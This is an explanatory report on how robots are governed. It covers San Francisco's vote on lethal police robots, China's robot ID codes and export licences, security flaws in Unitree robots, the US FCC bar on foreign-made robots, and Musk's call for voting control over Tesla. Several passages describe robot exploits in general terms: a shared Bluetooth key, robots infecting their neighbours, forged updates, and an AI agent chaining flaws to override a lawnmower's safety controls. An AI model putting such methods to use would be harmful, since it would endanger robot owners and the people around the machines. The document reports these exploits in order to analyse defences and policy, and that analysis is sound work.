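San Francisco ordinances need two votes, so the approval wasn't final. On 5 December the three supervisors who had opposed the policy joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall. The next day the board voted unanimously for a version that banned the police from using robots for deadly force, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press report. The police could still use robots to inspect dangerous scenes and remove bombs. The supervisors sent the question of deadly force back to a committee, so they could still allow it later. The amended policy needed one more vote.

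Some officials objected that nothing of substance had changed in a week. The robots and the policy were the same, but many more people had now heard about the policy. Dean Preston, one of the three opponents, said the public hadn't had enough time to respond before the first vote. Similarly, Oakland's police wanted to arm robots with shotguns but chose pepper spray instead after public opposition. At the time, San Francisco and Oakland were the only cities that had discussed lethal robots under the new law.

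San Francisco's board doesn't seem to have voted since then to allow lethal robots, so the ban probably still stands. The board reviews the policy every year, and a majority could change it.

AB 481 clearly made a difference. The police had owned some of these robots for twelve years, and without the law they might have used one as Dallas did, with no prior vote by elected officials. The law gave opponents a public document to object to and a deadline for objecting. But it guaranteed only that the decision would be made in public, and the first decision went against them.

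### What each board could refuse

San Mateo's permits let the county decide which businesses may operate robots and on what terms. The county can refuse to let a business use a particular robot at a particular address, or withdraw permission after an accident. It can also require features such as manual shutdown. But it can't stop the maker from selling the same model in Redwood City, and it has no control over software updates before they arrive.

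San Francisco's supervisors restricted how the police may use their robots, but the police kept the same dozen robots and the same officers to drive them. Robots that place explosive charges beside suspected bombs can also place them beside people, so the ban works only if officers obey it. It does give the officer at the controls a much better reason to refuse such an order, because she can point to a written rule that her chief has no authority to waive. Under AB 481, the board can also refuse to let the police have a robot at all. The police would need the supervisors' approval before buying humanoids, even unarmed ones.

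In both places, a private security company could avoid the stricter rules. AB 481 applies to law enforcement agencies, so a company wouldn't need a vote to approve robots that guarded an office. San Mateo would require permits if the robots patrolled a shopping centre, but probably not if they guarded a closed warehouse.

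## China's identity numbers and export licences for robots

China wants a list of every robot its factories make, and it started with humanoids in May 2026. The ministry in charge has since proposed making identity numbers compulsory for robots of all kinds and writing a binding ethics standard for humanoids. Separate rules that start on 29 December 2026 require exporters to have a licence for certain legged robots and for much of the software that runs them.

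### A number for each humanoid

On 22 May a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a "lifecycle platform" in Beijing, a database meant to track each humanoid from manufacture through sale, use and repair to scrapping. The committee's chair, Xie Shaofeng, comes from the ministry. Its five deputy chairs include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, according to SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026). The two largest makers of humanoids therefore help lead the committee that keeps records on their competitors' robots as well as their own.

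Each robot gets a 29-character code, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). The first two characters give the country of origin and the next four the manufacturer. The next six identify the model, including its technical specifications and level of capability. The last 17 are a serial number unique to that robot. Anyone who scans the code with a phone should be able to see the maker, model and production date.

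No part of the code identifies the owner or the operator. The code works like the number stamped on a car's chassis, whereas the FAA's drone register links a number to the person responsible. Guangming Daily mentions a humanoid in Macau that police took away after it reportedly startled passers-by in March. Police could have used a code to find out who built the robot, but to learn who had been using it, they would have had to ask the maker or seller. The platform is also supposed to cover sales, so it may record the buyer's name separately from the code.

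On launch day, the committee said it had already numbered more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models from more than 100 companies, according to Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry*. That was a large share of the humanoids Chinese firms had built by then, but probably not all. The robots may not have carried their numbers yet. Almost three weeks later, Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) still described dedicated "ID cards" as coming "in the future".

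### What the platform can hold

Liu Chuanhou, chief operating officer of a humanoid robot centre in Wuhan that registers machines for makers in Hubei province, gives the fullest description of the data. In Zhang (2026), *Hubei spearheads humanoid robot “ID” registration*, he says the code will give access to a robot's maintenance records and the settings in which it has worked, and will show its joint wear, battery condition and accuracy in real time. A company buying a used robot could check this history instead of testing the machine from scratch. Ticong (2026), in *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears*, adds that the live data could give early warning of worn parts.

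Liu was mostly describing a plan. By 11 May his centre had filed details of its first companies and products and tested generating codes, but was waiting for the standard before issuing official numbers.

The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the system also logs a robot's AI training data, and BGR's *China Has So Many Humanoid Robots* says it will make a robot's movements easier to trace, but the accounts in China's state media support neither claim. The state media accounts list the stages of a robot's life that the platform covers, from development to recycling, but don't specify what a maker must upload at each stage or how often. They also don't specify who can read anything beyond the basic entry, so a small manufacturer can't tell from them whether Unitree and AgiBot, through their seats on the committee, can see how often its robots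 break down.

### Whether makers have to enrol

State media disagree about whether the rules are mandatory. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", under which every humanoid sold or used in China must be on the platform. It also reports that makers must recall robots when they discover a common defect, and that nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped one. A few days later, Guangming Daily reported that only "group standards" existed so far and that mandatory national standards were still in preparation. Group standards are written by associations, and companies adopt them voluntarily under China's Standardization Law.

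Guangming Daily's account is more convincing because it is specific about the standards' legal status. A voluntary standard can contain the word "must" while binding only those who adopt it. The account also fits later events better. In August the ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, and Xinhua reported that the remaining work included defining a unique identifier and setting the rules for coding it. Even an industry standard, which a ministry issues for one sector, might not have made enrolment compulsory. The draft *Measures for the Administration of Industry Standards* (2023) called such standards voluntary and barred them from imposing licensing or registration requirements.

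Makers may still feel they have little choice but to join the scheme. Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu, Ningbo and more than 30 leading humanoid companies have signed agreements to do so. A city that buys robots for its hospitals could consider only those with a code.

In early November the ministry published draft interim measures on identification codes for robot products, which would be binding. They would cover factory arms and service robots as well as humanoids, and the public could comment on them until 5 December. IT之家 explains that the code would follow a voluntary national standard, also still under consultation, which becomes binding in practice once a government regulation cites it.

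According to *工信部发文，事关机器人* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, a manufacturer would have to put a permanent code on each robot before it left the factory. The code would have to be readable by people, scannable by machines and stored digitally in the robot, and the markings would have to be durable and hard to replace. The manufacturer would have to file the code on the official platform within 20 working days and would be responsible for the accuracy of the filing. For robots sold before the rule took effect, it would file its own serial numbers.

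A manufacturer could normally request codes for up to three times its previous year's output. A company that built 1,000 robots last year could get 3,000 codes, and would need to submit evidence of its production to get more. The platform would cancel any codes that the company had not filed by the end of the following January. These rules are probably meant to stop companies from hoarding or selling spare codes, which a thief could use to give a stolen robot a clean history.

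All these duties fall on manufacturers. According to CFi.CN, the draft doesn't require owners to register, operators to give their names or robots to send live data, so the first binding rule would require much less than the platform officials described in May.

### An accident in a shopping centre

Suppose a humanoid robot in a Wuhan shopping centre is lifting a crate onto a shelf when its arm drops, and the crate breaks a customer's foot. The shop leases the robot from a rental company, another firm services it, and the maker updated its software four days earlier, so each of the four companies has a reason to blame someone else.

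The November draft would guarantee that an inspector who scans the code learns the robot's maker, model and serial number. If the platform also holds the records Liu describes, she can see that the shoulder joint passed an inspection two weeks ago and that its wear was within limits that morning. If the robot's log then shows that the crate weighed 8 kg, under the maker's limit of 10 kg, the service firm and the shop look less likely to be at fault, and the update looks more likely to be the cause.

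The inspector might have learned this much from the robot's log and the service firm's paperwork, but a central register also lets her compare robots. Suppose 400 robots of this model received the update, and the model normally has about one arm drop per thousand robots per week. She would expect 0.4 drops that week. If the register shows six, the probability of at least that many occurring by chance is about 1 in 250,000, assuming the failures are independent. She can then be fairly sure that the robots share a defect, and the maker can use the register to identify the 400 to recall.

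If this was the only arm that dropped, and its joint had been worn past the limit for a month, she would turn to the service firm and to whoever ignored the warnings.

The register is useful only if its data is accurate, and much of that data would come from companies that could be harmed by disclosing it. After the Cruise crash, California's officials depended on the company to show them its video. A Chinese maker that saw six failures after an update would have a similar reason to report them late or mislabel them. Hospitals and shops could report injuries separately, which would make such failures harder to hide.

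If a remote worker had been moving the arm, the inspector would need the teleoperation company's own records, because Liu's list of data doesn't include who was commanding the robot. If those records were missing, she might not be able to tell who had moved the joint, even with complete data on the joint itself.

### The proposed ethics standard

On 2 December 2026 the ministry announced a plan to write a mandatory national standard called "Humanoid robots: ethical design requirements". *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (unwire.hk, 2026) correctly describes this as a proposed project, although some press reports called it the release of draft rules. The public could comment from 3 to 9 December on whether the ministry should start the project. *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (ABC Color, 2026) reports an 18-month period for writing the standard, so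 it is unlikely to be finished before the middle of 2028.

The standard would tie a unique, tamper-proof code to every humanoid. It would also set out the duties of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers, according to Global Times. This would fill a gap in the November draft, which deals with manufacturers, but the plan doesn't yet specify any duties for operators. One useful duty for them would be to record who commanded a robot and when.

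Most of the requirements announced so far protect the people around a robot. Its makers and operators would need informed consent to collect data. They would have to encrypt biometric data such as face scans, delete data by set deadlines and wipe the machine irreversibly before scrapping it. In private settings the robot would have to switch on safeguards automatically. It would also have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and get a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. Designers could not build it to encourage emotional dependence, and users would have to be able to turn off its "emotional mode" with one touch.

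The rules on deletion could make accidents harder to investigate. If a robot erased its camera images after 30 days, a customer who sued after 60 might find no evidence left. A scrapped robot would lose its whole memory, including any record of a fault that later appeared in others of the same model. The standard could require makers to preserve data after any injury. It could also require them to keep readings from the robot's joints for longer than video, since those readings reveal little about anyone.

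Unitree, AgiBot and UBTECH are helping to draft the standard, alongside public bodies and universities. These companies know in detail what a robot can log and how someone might tamper with its code. They also benefit from rules that their own machines already meet. It matters which company drafts the limits on emotional attachment, because a maker that earns money from companion robots would lose more from strict limits than one that sells to warehouses.

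China's science ministry issued guidelines earlier in the year that set more concrete limits on attachment. According to Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, developers should not optimise for longer use or deeper attachment. An inspector could check this by looking at what a company rewarded its model for during training, which is easier than judging whether a lonely person's affection for a robot is excessive.

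The ethics standard is one of nine mandatory standards that the ministry proposed together. Others cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data, recording systems and the management of the machines. The recording and management standards will probably have more influence than the ethics standard on who can watch or control a humanoid.

### Seeing a robot and directing it

A register detailed enough to settle the shopping centre case could also give the government a good deal of information about the people who live and work with robots. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* quotes an analysis by Six Degrees of Robotics, which argues that taking part "creates a continuous data relationship between the state and the machine itself". Officials have done little to ease this concern. At the launch, Yu Xiuming, vice president of the institute that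 helped write the specification, said the standards would enable "full-territory control" of humanoids.

How much the state could see depends on which data reaches the platform. The maker and model of a household's robot reveal little. Live battery readings would show when the family uses the robot, and so probably when someone is at home. Location data would show where a delivery robot had been, and camera images would show the inside of the flat. Official accounts establish only that the platform holds identity data and is meant to cover use and maintenance. The evidence for live readings is mainly what Liu has said about Hubei. No official account mentions tracking movements or accessing cameras, but this is only mildly reassuring because officials haven't published a list of what the platform excludes.

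The Chinese state can also get camera footage from many robots without a register. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the work of its intelligence agencies, so an agency could ask a robot's maker for the footage. The register would make this easier because the agency could use it to find out which company made a particular robot. Continuous live data would make a bigger difference, because officials could search data from every maker's robots at once without asking any company.

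The code identifies a robot but doesn't provide a channel for sending it commands. No published account describes a way for the platform to stop a humanoid, move it or change its software. The command channels still belong to the makers and operators. The state can already order a Chinese maker to send an update, and the maker knows its own serial numbers, so the register adds little to that power. It would add more if it listed owners across all brands, because officials could then order every maker to disable one person's robots.

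Electronic fences could give a government that monitors robots some control over where they go. Guangming Daily reports that standards are planned for these fences, which are software that keeps a robot out of a forbidden area or inside a permitted one. DJI's flight locks worked this way. If the government drew the boundaries for humanoids and could change them at any time, it could clear every robot from a burning building. It could also confine a critic's robots to a space too small for them to be useful. It couldn't use a fence to make robots arrest anyone, because that would require a different kind of command. Nobody has yet published who would draw the boundaries or whether an owner could appeal.

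Under the November draft, a maker couldn't lawfully ship a robot without a code from the official platform. A ministry that wanted to punish a company could refuse it codes, or delay them by taking months to examine its production records. This would give the ministry control over who may build robots, and it could leave fewer makers in charge of more machines, much as expensive licences could.

A register could also help people notice when someone has gathered too many robots. If a national register listed the operator of every robot and the people who own each operator, an official could see that one man controlled 5,000 humanoids through 50 companies. China's code records who made a robot, so at present it could at best show that one maker had built a great many.

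Finally, the register would be valuable to an intruder. Someone who copied it could identify robots of a model with known security holes, such as those researchers have found in Unitree's robots, and perhaps learn where they worked. The intruder would still have to break into the robots themselves. Keeping owners' names and live data in separate systems, with separate passwords, would reduce the damage, but it would also slow down the inspector in the shopping centre.

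### Licences to leave the country

On 30 November 2026 China's commerce ministry and customs authority announced that certain legged robots would need export licences, on the grounds that armies could use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of the criteria listed in Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots*.

| Criterion | Legged robots | Robots with wheeled legs |
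|---|---|---|
| Weight under rated load | 80 kg with batteries, or 65 kg without | The same |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | The same |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | The same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jumping distance | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Obstacle height | 30 cm | 80 cm |

The ministry presumably intends the communication criterion to be narrower than its literal wording, which would cover almost every modern robot dog because Wi-Fi is a radio signal. Rui Ma, a China technology analyst quoted in Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs*, expects little effect on many of Unitree's four-legged models, which are small and light. But Unitree's shares fell by more than 8% the next morning, according to Mondo, a news site in the Balkans.

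Robots with one or two legs don't need an export licence unless someone can assemble them into a controlled machine, so most finished humanoids can leave China without one. The rules on joints cover only those designed specifically for controlled robots. Such a joint needs a licence if its torque, or turning force, exceeds 200 newton-metres and it delivers more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram. For example, such a joint with 220 newton-metres of torque needs a licence if it weighs 2 kg (110 newton-metres per kilogram), but not if it weighs 2.5 kg (88 newton-metres per kilogram).

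The rules on software and know-how apply to all legged robots, including humanoids. Exporters need a licence for operating systems, simulators, systems for collecting data and training models, and platforms that link robots to the cloud, if they are designed specifically for legged robots. The ten controlled technologies include dexterous hands, navigation, task decisions and coordinating robot swarms. Technology for controlling movement is exempt if the buyer wants it for basic research.

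If a Spanish logistics company bought 200 Chinese humanoids, it could import the robots without a Chinese licence, but the maker might need one to supply the cloud platform that coordinates them. Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials* explains how such licences work under the same general rules. The exporter must document who will use the item and for what. A single licence covers one export to one user within a year. Exporters with a good record and an internal compliance system can get a general licence, which lasts up to three years and covers several users.

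In this examination, officials consider what the buyer intends to do with the robots, which most of the permits in California and the drone rules barely cover. But the officials rely largely on the buyer's paperwork. The Spanish company could resell the robots to a militia a year later, and Chinese inspectors would have a hard time finding out.

The export controls may matter more for updates than for the first sale. It is unclear from the published criteria whether a maker needs a new licence each time it sends a foreign customer a new version of a controlled operating system. If it does, the commerce ministry could delay improvements and security fixes to robots worldwide, though it has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, sees the rules as part of a wider set of measures that give Beijing more control over technologies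 in which China leads.

The ministry could make a foreign fleet less capable or leave it with a known fault by refusing a licence, but it couldn't direct the fleet's movements. The controls on swarm technology come closest to limiting how many robots one person can command, but they apply only to exports. Inside China, neither the codes nor the licences limit the size of a company's fleet.

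## Security flaws in Unitree robots and the US bar on new foreign-made models

A hacker can take control of a humanoid even if it has a valid identity code and an export licence. In 2025 and 2026, independent researchers repeatedly did this to robots made by Unitree, one of the two largest makers of humanoids. The US government cited some of their findings in July 2026, when it barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the American market.

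### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

The first case to alarm politicians in Washington concerned the Go1, an older robot dog. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for a cloud service supplied by another company. The key let them change the data and programs on customers' robots. Unitree said its newer models, including its humanoids, were not affected.

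Andreas Makris, who had found the Go1 problem, and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, then found a different flaw in the newer models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as vulnerable. Owners set up the robots' Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and the same secret key protected this feature on every robot. Someone who knew the key could take complete control of any of these robots within Bluetooth range. An infected robot could then find and take over others nearby. The flaw affected both dogs and humanoids because they all run software from a common source, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database.

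Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, according to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), published by AHA!, a group of security researchers. Makris and Finisterre disclosed the flaw publicly on 20 September. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

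The most detailed study comes from Alias Robotics, which develops security software for robots. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), its team took a G1 apart, copied and examined its software, and monitored its network traffic. The robot connected to outside servers within seconds of starting and reported to them every five minutes without notifying the user. A shorter paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), examines ten minutes of this traffic. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained battery readings, the robot's posture, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of active programs.

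Mayoral-Vilches also writes that sound and images left the robot, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the shorter paper, the team says it could not confirm this, and a 4.5-kilobyte report is far too small to hold video. However, the paper also gives a data rate of about one megabit per second to one server. At that rate, the robot would send about 39 megabytes in five minutes, more than 8,000 times the size of a report, and the researchers don't explain what the rest of the data was. The G1 does send sound and images unencrypted over its local network, so someone else on that network could intercept them.

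Unitree replied that its robots work offline unless the user connects them. According to Pandaily, a site that covers Chinese technology, the company says connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. The data that Alias captured mostly matches that account, although its researchers describe the servers as Chinese infrastructure.

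Researchers found more flaws in 2026. In February, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) reported two ways to gain complete control of a Go2. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in a US government database, an outsider could alter a software update and have Unitree robots accept it as genuine.

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme could take over the robot from Bluetooth range without a password. He needed a key specific to each robot, but Unitree's cloud service would give it to anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. He also got one G1 to attack another, though he tried this with only two robots in the same room.

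Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme at least $5,000, and he praised its cooperation. When he published his findings on 27 August, The Hacker News could not identify a confirmed fix for the flaws in the robot itself (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released new software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked that it does.

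### One key for a thousand robots

When robots share a key, an attacker who extracts it from one robot has the key to all of them. Suppose extracting a key takes an expert 20 hours. If 1,000 robots had separate keys, extracting them all would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. If they shared one key, it would take 20 hours, however many robots there were.

An attacker with the shared key must still get within Bluetooth range of each robot, but this is much less of an obstacle if robots can infect their neighbours. If every infected robot took over one more every ten minutes, one infected robot would become 1,024 in an hour and forty minutes, provided they were all close enough together. A thousand robots scattered across a thousand homes would be much safer from this kind of attack.

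Separate keys offer little protection if one server hands out all of them, as Unitree's did until the summer of 2026. They also don't help if every robot has the same software fault that lets an intruder in without a key. An attack that took weeks to develop for the first robot may then take minutes to repeat on the second.

The update server is an even more valuable target, because the robots are designed to accept the updates it sends. A maker could require two employees to sign each update with separate keys, a form of multi-party authorisation, and have the robots reject any update with only one signature. An intruder would then need both keys, though the company's owner might still be able to order both employees to sign.

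### What a licence or register would have caught

Licensing operators would probably not have exposed any of these flaws. A shift manager trained to shut down a serving robot cannot tell that it shares a key with every other robot of its model.

If a national register had listed who used each model, an official could have warned every owner within a day, though the register would not have revealed the flaws either. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he was worried about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He said the researchers had tried to contact the force before they published, but it ignored them.

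Licensing the product would have had a better chance of catching the shared key. This is a well-known mistake, and researchers found it without Unitree's help, so a competent examiner with access to the source code should have found it too. The 2026 flaws in the G1 would have been easier to miss, because they took an expert about three months to find and were partly in a cloud service outside the robot.

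An approval can also become outdated as attackers get better tools. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, describes an attack on a Hookii robotic lawnmower. AI had found 38 flaws in the mower, and an AI agent combined them to override its safety controls and the boundary that keeps it on the lawn. At least 267 mowers were exposed. The paper also promotes a defence product, so its claims about the remedy deserve more caution than its account of the flaws.

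A licence might have been most useful after the researchers reported the shared key. Unitree told them in July 2025 that a fix might take years, and it could keep selling the robots. A regulator with the power to suspend sales could have set a deadline for the fix.

### The bar on new foreign-made robots

The United States instead restricted robots according to where they are made. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell them there. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that cannot receive this authorisation. On 28 July 2026, in public notice DA 26-786, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list.

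The law requires the commission to list equipment once national security officials determine that it poses an unacceptable risk, and a group convened by the White House had sent such a determination the day before. The officials said that if the country depended on foreign robots, a break in supply could disrupt the economy and national security. They also said that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans.

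The determination cites the Go1 backdoor and the shared-key flaw, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). It also cites a flaw found in early 2026 that exposed camera feeds, microphones and maps from thousands of home robots, reportedly as many as 7,000.

The bar covers far more than humanoids. It applies to robots that move on the ground, work at a distance from their operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. They must also have a sensor, controlling software and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, which is slow by modern standards. Many robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers meet this definition. Fixed factory arms, medical devices and driverless cars are exempt, and drones have their own entry on the list.

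A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it passes the test in the Buy American Act. A company must manufacture it in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Suppose a firm in Ohio assembles a humanoid from $20,000 of components, of which $12,000 are American. The American share is 60%, so the robot counts as foreign. If the firm replaces $2,000 of foreign motors with American ones at the same price, the share rises to 70% and the robot passes, but a new model with the same mix would fail in 2029.

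People can keep using the robots they own, and shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC has already authorised, according to its fact sheet (FCC, 2026). *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree told investors its main existing products remain authorised. The bar may therefore leave models with known flaws on sale while keeping out a more secure successor.

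The commission's rules would also have stopped makers from changing the software of authorised robots, even to close a security hole. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the commission waived this restriction the same day for updates that reduce harm to consumers. The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes and lasts until at least 1 January 2029. If it ends then, makers could be barred from fixing known security holes in robots that are still in use.

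### Exemptions

A maker can ask for a "conditional approval". Only the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) can grant one, and its decisions are final. The maker must apply by 1 January 2028 and disclose its owners, its suppliers and where the robot's design and software come from. It must also submit a plan to move production to the United States, including how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest.

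The first approvals went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawnmowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Neither approval has an end date, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026), and each remains valid as long as the company keeps to its production plan and its products pass further vetting. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports that five more companies had received approvals by 26 October, four based in the United States and one in South Korea, which means that none of the seven is based in China.

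A security examination that required separate keys for each robot would address the flaws researchers found, but a promise to build a factory in Ohio would not. The department considers security, but Sidley describes the process as industrial policy.

### Two bills on government robots

The bar doesn't apply to federal purchases, so a federal agency could still buy a robot that the public can't. Two bills in Congress would close part of this gap, but they cover only robots from countries the United States regards as hostile.

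The American Security Robotics Act would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by foreign adversaries, particularly China, according to *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office. Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, introduced the bill on 26 March 2026. The Senate referred it to its homeland security committee, according to the U.S. Congress record *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026). House members introduced a companion bill on 2 April.

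Senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act, an older and narrower bill, on 20 November 2025, and it went to the banking committee, according to U.S. Congress' *Humanoid Robotics Oversight and Blocking of Obtainment from Totalitarians Act of 2025* (2025). NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use* (2026) reports that it would bar federal agencies and their contractors from using certain foreign humanoids. Neither bill seems to have left committee, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

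A third measure has got further. On 22 July the House passed its annual defence bill with a section that would stop the Department of Defense from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026). The section will become law only if it stays in the final version of the bill.

### Whether a robot's origin is a good guide to its risk

The best argument for excluding Chinese robots is that Beijing could order a Chinese maker to misuse its own update server, even if the robots had no security flaws. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the maker rightfully holds the keys. An American buyer can't test a robot for an order that Beijing hasn't given yet, so it may make sense to refuse the supplier in advance.

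However, the American rule fits this argument poorly. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes it as neutral between countries as written but widely understood to target China. The rule treats a Swedish lawnmower and a Chinese humanoid alike unless the Department of War exempts one. By contrast, the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars applies only to products linked to China or Russia.

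The definition of "foreign-produced" also doesn't depend on where a maker designs its robots or runs its servers. Unless another rule stopped it, a Chinese company could build humanoids in Texas from enough American parts and send them updates from China, while a South Korean company that built more secure robots in Seoul would need an exemption. The government can answer that it also wants a domestic supply of robots and parts, in case war or a trade dispute cuts off imports. The definition suits that aim much better, especially as China's new export licences could also restrict supplies.

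American companies have made similar mistakes. An attacker could use the digital certificate from one SharkNinja robot vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher saw signs of the command feature on about 674,000 machines in one region, although he took control only of a vacuum he had bought. SharkNinja fixed the problem through its cloud service in July 2026, so owners didn't have to do anything.

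The same article describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a robot dog that the US company Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in, and the Spanish cybersecurity agency that published the flaw knew of no fix. But an attacker would apparently have to join each robot's network separately, so this flaw is less useful than a shared key for taking over a whole fleet.

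None of this shows that all makers are equally careless. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of research on robot dogs, reports that many in the field treat Spot, made by the American firm Boston Dynamics, as a security benchmark, and finds flaws across Unitree's whole fleet. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers have examined Unitree unusually closely because its robots are cheap and easy to buy. He and his colleagues called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. That ranking deserves little weight, because their comparison lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, which their own findings contradict.

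A rule for all robot makers could require a separate key for each robot, updates that outsiders can't forge, and security flaws to be fixed by a set deadline. It would have covered both Unitree and SharkNinja. But it would not stop a government from giving orders to a maker, so there would still be a case for excluding some suppliers from sensitive uses, such as in power stations and police forces.

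### Who would be left to supply robots

Excluding suppliers can leave each remaining company in control of more robots. Suppose five makers each supply 20% of the humanoids in an American city, and the government bars three of them. If the other two eventually split the market equally, each company's update server will reach half the robots. Beijing will have less influence over the city's robots, but an intruder or malicious owner who controls one of the two servers could command two and a half times as many robots as before.

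The drone market suggests that such a bar can cut imports quickly, even when existing models stay on sale. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% year over year after the commission listed DJI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. American firms may fill the gap in robots, and more of them may survive with less Chinese competition. Several of the approvals so far went to companies much less famous than Tesla or Boston Dynamics, which is mildly encouraging. But Chinese firms now make most of the world's humanoids, and new American firms could take years to offer as much choice.

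The exemptions also give the Department of War considerable influence over makers. It decides which foreign-produced robots companies may sell to the public, and a company can lose its approval if it departs from its production plan or fails later vetting. A company that depended on an approval might hesitate to refuse the department's other demands, such as access to its robots' data. There is no sign that the department has made such a demand. A second agency could share the decision, as the Department of Homeland Security can for power inverters, but a right to appeal to a court or an independent panel would protect makers better.

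Chinese analysts quoted in Ma's article warn that the restrictions could slow American robotics research. The analysts have an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable because many laboratories use Unitree's cheap robots. K&L Gates reports that the commission has also proposed cutting from 4,000 to 40 the number of unauthorised foreign robots a company may import for research and development. Forty would be plenty for a security test but might be too few for a company that wanted to train AI on a large fleet.

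## Tesla's Optimus and Elon Musk's demand for voting control

If new foreign models stay out of the American market, domestic makers such as Tesla may sell more of the robots there, so it matters who controls those makers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, raised this question on an earnings call on 22 October 2025, after a shareholder asked about the challenges of bringing Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, to market. Musk ended his answer by wondering whether he could build an "enormous robot army" and then "just be ousted at some point in the future". He said he wanted "not control but a strong influence" over the robots.

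Accounts of the call differ slightly. Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army*, a hostile article, quotes Musk as worrying about "how much money and control" he has at Tesla. IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction*, which draws on Reuters, quotes him as saying "how much voting control". He added that he wasn't going to spend the money. Electrek put his stake at the time at about 13% and the stake he wanted at about 25%. He had said the larger stake would give him more control "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

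### Whether shareholders should be able to fire a robot builder

Suppose a founder sells a million robots and promises that none will ever spy on its owner. He can keep that promise only while he runs the company. If shareholders replace him, his successor can use a single update to make the robots already in people's homes spy on their owners. The shareholders might want this if the data is worth enough. A founder they can't easily remove can turn the money down. This is probably the best argument for giving Musk more votes, although he said little on the call about what he would use his influence for.

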